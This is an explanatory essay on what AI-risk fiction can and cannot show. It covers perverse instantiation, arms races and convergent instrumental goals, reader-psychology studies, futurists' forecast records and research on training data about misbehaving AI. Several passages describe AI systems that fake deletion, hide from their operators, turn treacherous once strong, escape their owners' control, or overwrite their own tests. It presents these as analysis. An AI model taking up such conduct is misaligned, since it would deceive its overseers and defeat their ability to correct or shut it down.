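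Researchers could get better evidence without building a superintelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes randomly giving research teams different amounts of computing power. If teams with a tenth of the chips found improvements almost as quickly, hardware would matter less than the pessimists think, and the higher estimates of r would become more credible. If those teams fell far behind, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips would probably achieve much less than Good expected. The post also proposes measuring improvements from better data separately from those due to better algorithms. Past efficiency gains combine the two, and a future AI system might be much better at producing one than the other.

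## What a story can show about a risk

A growth model can estimate how fast machines might improve, but it doesn't include people, so it can't show how a machine might harm them. A story can show this by making an abstract mechanism concrete. For example, a system may satisfy the wording of its goal but defeat the purpose. A story can illustrate this with a hospital robot that is ordered to prevent falls and straps every patient to the bed. This isn't evidence about real hospital robots, but it makes the abstract idea clear.

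### Four uses of a story

The most familiar use of a story is to make a mechanism understandable. Without any theory, readers of Grimm's legend can see from the overgrown golem that a safeguard can stop working because the thing it controls has grown.

Stories can also show that a description is consistent. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" follows machines that design better machines through several generations without running into a contradiction, although a simple argument that von Neumann set out in 1948 seemed to prove that no machine could do this. The story is only mild reassurance, because an author can skip the hard steps and readers forgive a lot. In "The Last Question", a man badly miscalculates how soon humanity will fill the universe, and the story still works.

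A plot may also expose a hidden assumption. In his argument, Good assumes that a machine able to design a better machine will do so, and a reader who laughs at Granholm's SUPERVAC has noticed that assumption.

Philosophers often use thought experiments for this purpose. In a 1984 BBC lecture that Hipple quotes, John Searle described a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. If running the right program is all it takes to have a mind, this contraption could have one. Searle rejected that premise and expected his listeners to find the conclusion absurd, though Hipple reads the conclusion as Searle's own claim. The example makes explicit the assumption that a mind's material does not matter, but it can't settle whether the assumption is true. A listener who thinks brain cells are just as unlikely a material as beer cans may accept the conclusion.

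Fiction also supplies shared words and concepts. "Robot" comes from Čapek, and lukeprog credits the concept of a self-propagating computer worm to John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Such words save a lot of explanation, but they can also introduce ideas that nobody has argued for, as "Frankenstein" does when people apply it to technology in general.

Hipple recommends science fiction to scholars as a ready-made collection of thought experiments. When a reader questioned the value of lukeprog's timeline, he answered that there had always been a remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't met elsewhere, and that he had not found one. But he was writing in 2012, when other authors had already stated many of the same ideas in plain prose. For two of the three risks below, the earliest source in his timeline is a story, so fiction may have described those risks first, even if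 specialists have little left to learn from it.

None of the three risks requires an intelligence explosion, although two of the plots include a machine that improves itself.

### "With Folded Hands": an instruction obeyed too literally

If people give a machine an instruction that omits something they care about, the machine may carry out the instruction so thoroughly that they lose it. Nick Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation". In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), as lukeprog summarises it, a race of machines follows a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". The machines interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise the people who resist.

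Suppose a day's skiing injures one skier in a thousand. A machine that counts only injuries will close the slopes, because no injuries are better than one. It would also close them if skiing injured one person in a billion. Its designers could reopen the slopes by giving it points for enjoyment, but then they would also have to list privacy, friendship, the freedom to make mistakes and everything else that people value. The machine would sacrifice anything missing from the list for the smallest gain in safety. lukeprog describes this as the complexity and fragility of human values, meaning that there are many of them and that leaving out one may ruin the result.

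Williamson's directive also contains a conflict, because a machine that obeys an order to go away may be unable to guard the person who gave the order. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which Hipple reproduces, settle such conflicts by ranking the duties. A robot must obey orders unless they conflict with the First Law, which forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Taken literally, this ranking would let a robot ignore anyone who asked to go skiing, since skiers can get hurt. "With Folded Hands" challenges the assumption that a machine is safe if it puts human safety first.

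Much of the plot, including how much the machines control, is there for drama. The risk also exists on a smaller scale. A program that ran a single care home could make the same mistake, and the residents would lose their walks in the garden instead of their whole way of life.

The lobotomies matter to the plot, even though they look like the most obvious horror to cut, because they stop people from correcting the machines. If people could rewrite the directive after one bad week, the machines' overly literal obedience would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. A version without lobotomies would need something else to prevent correction, such as machines that ignore complaints or owners who have forgotten how to change the instruction.

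### *Colossus*: a race that hands control to machines

Two rival powers may each hand their decisions to a machine because they fear the other's machine, although both would prefer to keep people in charge. Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) puts the United States and the Soviet Union in this position. According to lukeprog, they race to build superintelligent computers, and one computer improves itself enough to take control of the planet.

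Cade, a non-fiction writer quoted by lukeprog, warned of much the same danger in the same year. A government that built a superhuman machine would want to use it for major decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make its decisions worse, but giving it all the information would amount to surrendering control of the country. Yet any major nation led by such a machine would soon dominate the world, so someone would eventually build one. Other nations would then have to do the same or submit. Cade expected this to end in a single authority over the whole Earth.

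The trap depends on how the leaders rank the outcomes. In the made-up ranking below, 4 is the best result for a country and 1 is the worst.

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival hands control to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps human control | 3 | 1 |
| Country hands control to a machine | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the country gains by handing over control. The rival reasons the same way, so both finish with 2 when both could have had 3. But the 4 is right only if leaders would see world domination by their own machine as a victory. If they expected the machine to rule them too, they might rank that outcome last and have no reason to begin the race. Cade's argument works best if leaders underestimate how much control they are giving up, or if they fear foreign rule more than rule by a machine.

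The race is less prominent in the 1970 film of the novel, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, at least in Hipple's description. Charles Forbin builds Colossus for the American government so that human error cannot start a nuclear war. As soon as it is running, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and contacts it. When the men in charge cut the connection, Colossus looks for other routes. The two computers merge, set off nuclear warheads in American and Russian silos to discourage resistance, and order executions. In its closing speech, Colossus announces that its builders wanted it to prevent war and that it has done so.

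That speech is closer to Williamson's theme than to Jones's. Colossus does what its builders asked, but they had not imagined peace on those terms. A viewer could easily think only about literal obedience and miss why two governments built such machines.

In the film, Forbin sensibly makes Colossus impregnable, because an enemy could disable a weaker system before attacking. But the same defences also keep out its owners, who lose all control of it. In ordinary security planning, people tend to assume that defending a system against enemies won't reduce their own control over it.

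Colossus's merger with Guardian could be removed from the story without changing the risk. In Cade's version, one nation's machine defeats the others and the world still ends up under a single authority. The executions and the closing speech could also be removed, because two governments would still have given up decisions that neither dared take back while the other's machine was running. The tyranny is harder to remove without changing the risk, because it requires machines whose aims conflict with those of the people they govern. If both machines served people faithfully, people would still lose control because of the race, but they might live quite well afterwards.

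### *The Adolescence of P1*: a program that hides

A program with no wish to live may still hide from its operators, because it cannot finish its task if they delete it. Surviving and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so very different systems might pursue both. Writers on AI risk call these convergent instrumental goals.

Suppose a program scores a point for every theorem it proves, and it proves 100 a month. Its operators plan to delete it at the end of its first month. If they do, its final score is 100. If it fakes its deletion and runs unnoticed on other people's computers for five years, at a tenth of its old speed, it scores another 600. The program therefore has a good reason to hide, even if it feels no fear.

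The plot of Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) follows this reasoning. According to lukeprog, P1 starts as a program that can only learn to break into new computer systems and spread through them. Later it finds ways to improve its intelligence and begins to protect itself and acquire resources. It fakes its own death, gains power in secret, and eventually acts against humans. Bostrom calls this last step a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves harmlessly while it is weak and turns harmful once it is strong enough.

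P1's fake death exposes an assumption operators constantly make, that a program has stopped running once it stops responding. The people who believe they have killed P1 would see the same thing whether they had deleted it or it had deceived them.

The risk arises only if the program can foresee its deletion and has a goal that extends beyond that date. A program that scored points only for this month's theorems would gain nothing by hiding. Readers may well overlook these unexciting conditions, because a character in a novel naturally wants to go on living and they don't expect the author to explain why. The staged death scene is unnecessary, since a spare copy on a forgotten computer would serve P1 just as well. The turn against humanity is also unnecessary, at least if the program can get what it needs without a fight, although it would still be using other people's computers.

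### Machines that seem too human

Many people object that stories like these do more harm than good because they portray machines as human, spiteful or embodied. Ed Finn, in a New York Times article quoted by Good Authority, called "killer robot" stories a dangerous way to think about AI, since stories influence decisions about how such systems should work. Someone whose idea of a dangerous machine comes from the evil robot woman in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) may watch for metal limbs and hatred, and trust a polite program that has neither.

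Stories can also mislead people about remedies. In several *Star Trek* episodes that Hipple describes, Captain Kirk defeats a powerful computer by persuading it that it has failed at its task, so it destroys itself. This makes a satisfying ending, but there is no obvious reason a real machine would react to an argument that way.

The objection is fair to *Metropolis* but less fair to the three stories above. The trouble with Williamson's machines is their devotion to human welfare. P1 has no body. Colossus has a flat, metallic voice and shows no malice. When the head of the CIA in the film calls Colossus a "persistent devil" and "he", then corrects himself, the President warns him, "Don't personalize it, Grauber. The next stop is deification."

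People also see machines as persons without fiction's help. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly rephrased users' typed remarks as questions. Hipple quotes his report that people who knew well that it was a machine soon forgot, asked to talk to it in private, and insisted that it understood them.

Still, the objection is partly right. A film-maker has to give Colossus a voice so that the audience can follow what it is doing, and the voice makes it seem like a tyrant with opinions. Technical vocabulary has the same problem, since "treacherous" is a word for false friends. A better illustration of skill without malice may be Dr. Nim, a plastic toy sold in the 1960s that Hipple also discusses. It uses falling marbles that tip levers to play expertly at Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing marbles. A child can lose to it repeatedly without supposing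 that it wants to win, but it would not hold an audience's attention for a whole film.

A reader can solve much of the problem by retelling the plot without the machine's personality. If the danger disappears when the machine isn't angry, as it surely would in a story about a robot's revenge, the story was about anger. The three examples above are still dangerous when retold this way.

### What readers learn from fiction

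Experiments could test whether readers take away the mechanism and leave the drama behind, but psychologists have mostly tested the simpler question of whether people learn facts from stories. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing information about the real world, some of it wrong, and took a general knowledge test after a short delay. A typical error in such studies is the claim that St. Petersburg is the capital of Russia. Readers gave more correct answers after reading correct facts and more wrong answers after reading false ones. Reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect.

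The readers knew they were using the stories. Even so, reading a story made them more likely to believe they had already known its facts, including false ones that people who hadn't read the story rarely gave as answers.

Knowing the truth does not protect readers from a story's errors either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people repeated errors from stories even when they had answered the same questions correctly, and with the highest confidence, on an earlier test.

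Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that warning students that stories might contain mistakes did not help them resist the errors. Nor did giving them easier texts, written for twelve-year-olds instead of school leavers. Having students press a key whenever they noticed an error did help, but readers still repeated 5 per cent of the errors they had spotted, according to a summary of the research by Dreyer (2013).

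In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) tested general claims about how the world works, which are a little closer to claims about machines seizing power than facts about capital cities are. They gave 28 students a nineteen-page story whose characters discuss sixteen topics, with half the claims true and half false. One false claim was that seat belts do not save lives. After seven and a half minutes of puzzles, the students judged whether statements were true in everyday life. They made twice as many mistakes about topics the story got wrong as about those it got right. A separate group of students who had not read the story picked the true version about 92 per cent of the time, so the topics were not obscure. In later experiments, readers made substantially fewer mistakes when they were asked to correct the errors as they read.

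Fiction about AI is worrying because people can absorb its false claims in the same way as its true ones. Someone who learns from *Star Trek* that a computer may keep a population peaceful by taking away its freedom may also learn that a clever argument will switch the computer off. A 2014 study by Rapp and other colleagues offers some reassurance. It found that readers relied less on false information when the story had an unrealistic setting, as fantasy and science fiction often do. *Memory of fictional information* (2023), a theoretical paper, also proposes that people mostly keep fact and fiction separate in memory, partly by tracking where information came from, but that fiction can still influence their attitudes to the real world.

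### Films and opinions about autonomous weapons

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young looked for such an influence in a 2018 study, which they describe on Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. They also asked which popular films and series people had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when they answered the questions about weapons.

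Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them. Answering the film questions first made no significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, especially if they answered the film questions first. When Carpenter and Young asked people to explain their views, only a few mentioned science fiction.

Carpenter and Young did not control who watched the films, and people who already distrusted military technology may have enjoyed such films more, so the link with heavy viewing does not show that the films changed anyone's mind. The researchers did control the order of the questions, which makes its effect better evidence, but the order mattered only within a small group. If 100 of the 1,000 people counted as heavy viewers, for example, the comparison would be between two groups of about 50, and chance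 could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points.

The lack of a general effect is not conclusive either. A question about *The Terminator* is a much weaker stimulus than the film, and nearly everyone in the sample probably knew the idea of killer robots long before the survey. Two more recent studies, by Brewer and colleagues (2022) and Nader and colleagues (2022), found that watching science fiction predicts people's attitudes to AI, but this is again a correlation and doesn't show which causes which.

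Experiments that give people something to read avoid this difficulty. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. Such stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, they did not reduce trust in politics. An author who writes about a computer dictatorship to encourage caution may instead make readers more willing to justify radical action.

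Only one of the experiments directly addresses whether fiction makes a mechanism easier to understand. *The life history theory of the Lord of the Rings* describes a randomised trial with students learning life history theory, the part of biology that explains how living things divide their energy between growth, survival and reproduction. Some read an article that taught the theory through Tolkien's characters, and others read a factual one. Students who read the Tolkien version found it clearer, more memorable and more fun, and became more interested in the subject. They also thought it had helped them more in the exam, but they did no better on the relevant questions.

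Both groups read an explanation of the theory, which a novel seldom provides, so someone who learns about arms races only from *Colossus* has less to learn from than either group. That person may wrongly believe they understand the subject. A simple check would be to ask them for an example of the same trap that doesn't involve computers.

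## Why a story is not evidence of how likely a risk is

A reader who finishes *Colossus* may understand its arms race perfectly and still have no idea how likely such a race is. Even so, a gripping novel or film can leave people feeling that its events might really happen. The feeling would be reasonable if the story were evidence of the risk. The argument that it isn't runs as follows:

1. An observation supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false.
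2. Authors, publishers and film studios choose stories mainly because they expect people to enjoy them.
3. People enjoy stories about a danger whether or not the danger is real.
4. Such stories would therefore exist in either case, so their existence is almost no evidence of the danger.

The first premise is a basic principle of probability. The third is easy to check in a bookshop, which probably stocks more books about vampires than about kitchen fires. The second has exceptions because some authors write to warn people, so the conclusion includes the word "almost".

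### From 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a risk is real, then learns that a novel about it exists. The figures in this example are invented.

| Chance of the novel if the risk is real | Chance of the novel if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the risk afterwards |
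|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 1 | 10 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 90 per cent | 1.06 | 10.5 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 10 per cent | 3 | 25 per cent |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible risks, 100 are real. Authors have written about 95 of the real ones and 810 of the other 900. Of the 905 risks that appear in stories, 95 are real, which gives the 10.5 per cent.

The last row requires an unusual author. For example, an engineer who knows of a fault in her company's hospital robots, but isn't allowed to discuss it, might turn it into a novel. She would probably have written about something else if there were no fault. A reader who knew about her job could therefore treat the book as some evidence of a fault, but the same plot from a stranger would be very weak evidence.

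Stories about a risk are not independent observations, because writers read each other and studios copy what sold last year. Once one story about rebellious robots has succeeded, more will follow whether or not robots are dangerous, so the later ones add hardly any evidence. It is therefore a mistake to apply the ratio of 95 to 90 once for each story, which would raise the probability to 16 per cent after ten stories and 96 per cent after a hundred.

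On the same figures, the complete absence of stories would matter more. It would lower the probability from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent, because a real risk is less likely than an imaginary one to have no stories about it. This holds only for risks that make good stories. The small number of thrillers about badly labelled medicine, for example, is no reason to think it less dangerous.

A story may also contain an argument. In *R.U.R.*, Dr. Gall explains why shareholders, governments and manufacturers all keep the Robot factory running, and his reasoning might persuade someone that a real industry would behave the same way. But the reasoning would be just as persuasive in an essay, and a reader can check it against real industries without relying on the story.

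### What a plot leaves out

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky reports that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He calls this a fallacy. His main objection is that storytellers do not use probability distributions, which list the possible outcomes and give each one a probability. In his parody of a story that does, a hero boarding an alien ship has a 30 per cent probability of carrying a titanium sword, 20 per cent a crowbar, 45 per cent a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge, and 5 per cent something else.

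An author can make the characters uncertain, but has to decide details such as what the hero is holding. Few readers would want a whole book that left such details undecided.

Authors can also skip whatever they cannot explain, and stories about AI often skip the step that matters most to a forecaster. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* complains that science fiction writers tend to skip the moment when machines become conscious. In Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981), a few paragraphs near the end reveal that the machine villain grew by itself from a piece of an abandoned government security program. In *The Terminator* (1984), the military computer Skynet simply "got smart". Campbell does show his machines being built in "The Last Evolution", but the crucial advance comes from Roal's guess about hydrogen. These authors did nothing wrong, since readers had agreed to accept the premise, but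 they gave no reason to believe it.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people who start from a story skip most of the work of forecasting, which he measures in bits of information. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so ten bits are enough to find which of 1,024 lockers holds a key. The question of whether the key is in locker 618 has only two possible answers, but unless there is already some reason to pick that locker, the answer is almost certainly no.

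He uses an illustrative figure of 100 bits for the evidence needed to support the idea that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*. After 98 bits, the odds against it would have fallen from about 10³⁰ to 1 down to 4 to 1. Seven more bits would make it about 97 per cent certain. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the possibility worth discussing, but a film gets people to discuss it without any evidence.

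Few people believe films are prophecies. Yudkowsky points out that people who had seen *The Terminator* did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the film's nuclear war. He thinks they treat the film more like a historical case from another planet and ask whether history will repeat itself.

Yudkowsky once did this himself. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone doubted that brain-computer links would make people much cleverer, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who has advanced technology but does not seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries. He decided he should have said that Vinge chose to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might or might not include his best forecast. Vinge's choice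 can then carry a little weight as evidence, because he knew a lot about computers, but the events of the story carry none.

### Good stories and dull disasters

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) describes what he calls good-story bias. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the dangers that make good stories and underestimate the rest. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and without being replaced. He thinks this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, though it would not be much fun to watch.

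The stories discussed earlier fit this pattern. Campbell leaves Roal and Trest alive under their dome, and Čapek spares Alquist. An author who killed every character in the first scene would have none left to discuss what happened. These characters survive because the story needs them, which is no reason to expect survivors in a real disaster.

One of the disasters on Bostrom's list would be hard to film because it has no war or villain and the plot ends almost as soon as it begins. Someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

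Correcting for good-story bias does not necessarily make the future look safer. A person who had thought robot armies too likely should lower that estimate, but should also raise their estimates for duller disasters they had never taken seriously. Bostrom thinks their estimate of the total risk might well go up.

He presents the bias as a supposition, though, and admits that the evidence on how people misjudge risks is ambiguous. Experiments on readers support the idea that fiction can affect beliefs, but they do not show how much anyone should correct for this. It is also easy to overcorrect. Nuclear war is still a serious danger, even though it has been a popular subject for films for decades.

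### Why detail makes a plot less likely

Details make a story more convincing, but each one is another thing that has to be true. Suppose a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the chance of all ten happening is only 11 per cent. If each step had a 90 per cent chance, it would be 35 per cent.

People do not seem to make this calculation by instinct. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, a 1983 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reported a series of experiments on it. In the most famous one, students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice at university. The researchers asked 142 of them whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second answer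 cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

Some of the students may have misread the question, taking "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Another experiment largely avoids this problem, because no participant saw both versions. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second group's was 0.47 per cent, although the second event is only one way the first could happen.

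The invasion gives forecasters a good reason for relations to break down, which they might not have thought of themselves. A competent novelist provides causes throughout the story, so a plot can seem more probable as it gets longer, even though each added event can lower its probability but never raise it.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a chain of events can also make the result look too unlikely, because the early steps may make the later ones almost certain. For example, a machine that already controls every nuclear weapon is likely to win the war that follows. Someone who gives each of ten steps 80 per cent out of habit, without considering how the earlier steps affect the later ones, may get a figure that is far too low.

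### Many routes to the same disaster

The improbability of one plot also does not show that the overall risk is low. A novel about a shipwreck might involve a drunken captain, a faulty chart and a jealous first mate. That exact combination has probably never occurred, but ships sink for many other reasons.

If ten independent routes to a disaster each had an 11 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one would happen would be about 69 per cent. In practice, routes often share a step. If all ten required a superhuman machine and there were only a 20 per cent chance that anyone would ever build one, the total could not be higher than 20 per cent, however many routes there were.

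Bostrom suggests estimating humanity's chances by listing the ways it could fail, giving each a probability, and subtracting the total from one. This is sound if the list counts each disaster only once. At their unrounded 10.7 per cent each, the ten routes above would add up to 107 per cent, because the sum counts twice any world in which two routes succeed. Extinction by one cause excludes later extinction by another, so simple addition suits his subject better than it suits shipwrecks. His list also includes dangers that nobody has foreseen, which no novelist could write about.

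We therefore have to base the probability of losing control of advanced machines on evidence about machines and the people who build them, such as estimates of how strongly better software speeds up further improvement. Showing that *Colossus* is far-fetched rules out only one way of losing control.

### Rejecting a claim because it resembles science fiction

If stories about runaway machines would exist whether or not the risk is real, they are not evidence for or against it. But people often treat a claim's resemblance to science fiction as a reason to reject it.

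When Chalmers presented his argument about the singularity at the City University of New York, a philosopher in the audience decided that Chalmers read too much science fiction and could no longer snap out of it. He added that the television series *Battlestar Galactica* had the same basic ideas and was much more entertaining.

He also objected that Chalmers was extrapolating without understanding what produces intelligence and had not defined his three levels of AI. He thought that hedging a conclusion with "absent defeaters" meant only that the claim was true unless something made it false. These objections may or may not succeed, and Chalmers's article has answers to some of them. But they don't depend on the existence of stories about robots, and the critic's joke about science fiction adds nothing to them.

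Popular Science makes the same argument at greater length. It calls the singularity the "rapture for nerds" and suggests that people in power may be ignoring it because they recognise it as science fiction. The article points out that a science fiction writer proposed the idea and that its consequences are described in the language of the genre. Vinge's 1993 paper leaves him open to this complaint because it refers to a short story by Greg Bear when it says that the transition might take only hours. The complaint would be fair if he had meant the story as evidence. But Good was a statistician, and readers can examine his 1965 argument without knowing that Vinge wrote fiction.

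The article also contains real evidence, in the form of failed forecasts by two founders of AI research. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he said that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI in three to eight years. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, including Vinge's and Kurzweil's, whether or not the singularity resembles fiction.

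The article's other main argument comes from Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist, who said that engineers were only building better and better specialised systems. He said that people fifty years earlier would have expected the first computer that beat humans at chess to also write poetry and have a conception of right and wrong, but the real one was nothing like that. Later events could test Naam's claim about specialised systems, but not the description of the singularity as a faith. His claim now looks weak, because a single language model can write verse, converse and program a computer.

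A risk's resemblance to fiction can be a reason to give less weight to how many people believe in it. If many people believe in a risk only because they have seen the films, their belief is not evidence, because they would hold it whether or not the risk were real. Someone who had raised their own estimate from 10 to 30 per cent because of this widespread belief should go back to 10 per cent, but would need another reason to go lower.

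### Authors who know their subject

Some science fiction writers are scientifically trained and think hard about the future, so their guesses might deserve attention. To check this, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports the results. Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to answer people who doubted that anyone could say anything useful about the distant future.

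Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and extracted every prediction it could find about technology and its effects. It scored each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The last column includes only those that Arb rated as difficult, meaning they went beyond the trends of the time or were oddly detailed.

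| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous cases | Correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44 per cent | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47 per cent | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32 per cent | 1 of 17 |

Asimov's successes are the most impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were much safer, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel.

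Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as one might expect of thoughtful people making casual guesses. The scoring is open to dispute. When Karnofsky posted the article on LessWrong, a reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The reader has a point, since the first human flew in space twelve years later, but correcting that score would raise Heinlein's rate only from 32 to 33 per cent.

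A bigger difficulty is that a success rate can't be turned into a likelihood ratio without knowing how often such predictions would come true if made at random. If that background rate were 10 per cent, a success rate of 44 per cent would mean that a prediction by Asimov multiplied the odds of the event by about seven. If it were 44 per cent, his predictions would provide no evidence. Nobody has measured the background rate, and Karnofsky admits that he had to judge for himself how hard the predictions were.

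Arb scored no stories, so even a generous reading of its results is not evidence that stories predict well. It used essays, non-fiction books and interviews, in which writers were at least trying to say what would happen. In a story, the same writer may choose whatever makes the best plot. Big Issue reports that Asimov denied having any gift of prophecy, and used to recall that his story "Everest", published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit, predicted that no one would ever climb the mountain.

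Specialists who forecast without telling stories are not always much more accurate. Karnofsky cites an assessment of Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, which found almost three times as many false or mostly false predictions as true or mostly true ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own forecasts for the year ahead. Its *Predictions* page gives a success rate of 57 per cent for 69 forecasts, counting partial successes as half. In an analysis of the forecasts made up to 2024, the rate was 75 per cent for those about what companies would do and what people would adopt, and 38 per cent for those about geopolitics.

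These rates are hard to compare with Arb's, since a forecast for next year is usually easier than one for 2014 made in 1964. But the publisher can at least calculate its rate, because it wrote each forecast so that somebody could later mark it wrong. It would be much harder to grade *R.U.R.*

### A story written as a forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues wrote the story *AI 2027* (2025) as a forecast. Its dated instalments describe how OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its own research and produces superhuman machines. They include figures that readers can check, such as scores on programming tests. In one of the story's two endings, the race continues and the machines kill everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people survive.

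In 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's speed, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that speed, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three. The authors graded their own work, but they reported a shortfall. Anyone can repeat the grading from the published text, whereas "The Last Evolution" can't be graded in a comparable way.

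The accuracy of the story's early predictions is weak evidence about its ending. Many people who thought catastrophe unlikely also expected AI systems to get better at programming in 2025. If we would expect the same first year in both the alarming future and the harmless one, a correct prediction of that year has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely helps distinguish them. The story's two endings share the same opening chapters, so the accuracy of those chapters doesn't favor either ending.

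The narrative form also limits how much uncertainty the text can express, so the estimates and reasoning behind the scenario were published separately, with probabilities spread over a range of years. A sceptic can find the arguments for the scenario's assumptions in those documents. Writing a plot can still expose contradictions in a forecast, because the writer has to say what everyone is doing in the same month.

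### Stories as training data

Language models learn from text that includes stories and arguments about AI that deceives people or seizes power. A model might learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, and the stories would then help cause the behavior they describe.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a version of this in 2025. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* concerns models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. Nathan Hu and colleagues generated two sets of documents, one claiming that Claude often did this and one claiming that it never did. Neither set demonstrated the behaviour. Models trained on the first set flattered users and reasoned deceptively more often, and sometimes tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Further training, similar to what companies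 give their products, removed the most serious misbehaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues studied an earlier stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text described AI behaving badly or well. The models chose harmful actions more often when the text included extra documents about misbehaving AI, but extra documents about well-behaved AI had a larger effect, reducing the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

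Both experiments used text that the researchers had generated, so they do not show how Čapek's or Campbell's fiction affects a model. The models in the 2026 experiment were also small by current standards. But the researchers controlled what text the models were given, so the experiments, unlike the surveys of film-goers, can show that the text caused the difference.

If the effect carries over to the most capable systems, stories about dangerous machines are one cause of the danger. They are then also evidence of it in a strict statistical sense, since anything that makes an outcome more probable has a likelihood ratio above 1. But this does not make their plots forecasts. Suppose such text in the training data raises the chance that a particular model misbehaves from 10 to 12 per cent. Anyone who knows the text is there should estimate 12 per cent, and reading one of the stories would not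 change that estimate. Whether the author understood computers is also irrelevant, because a ridiculous story might influence the model as much as a careful one.

Removing a cause can also prevent its effect, whereas removing evidence of a risk does not change the risk. If a company left all the stories about treacherous machines out of its training data, its next model might be somewhat safer. Destroying every copy of *AI 2027* would not change how likely its forecast is to come true, unless the copies were also in the training data.
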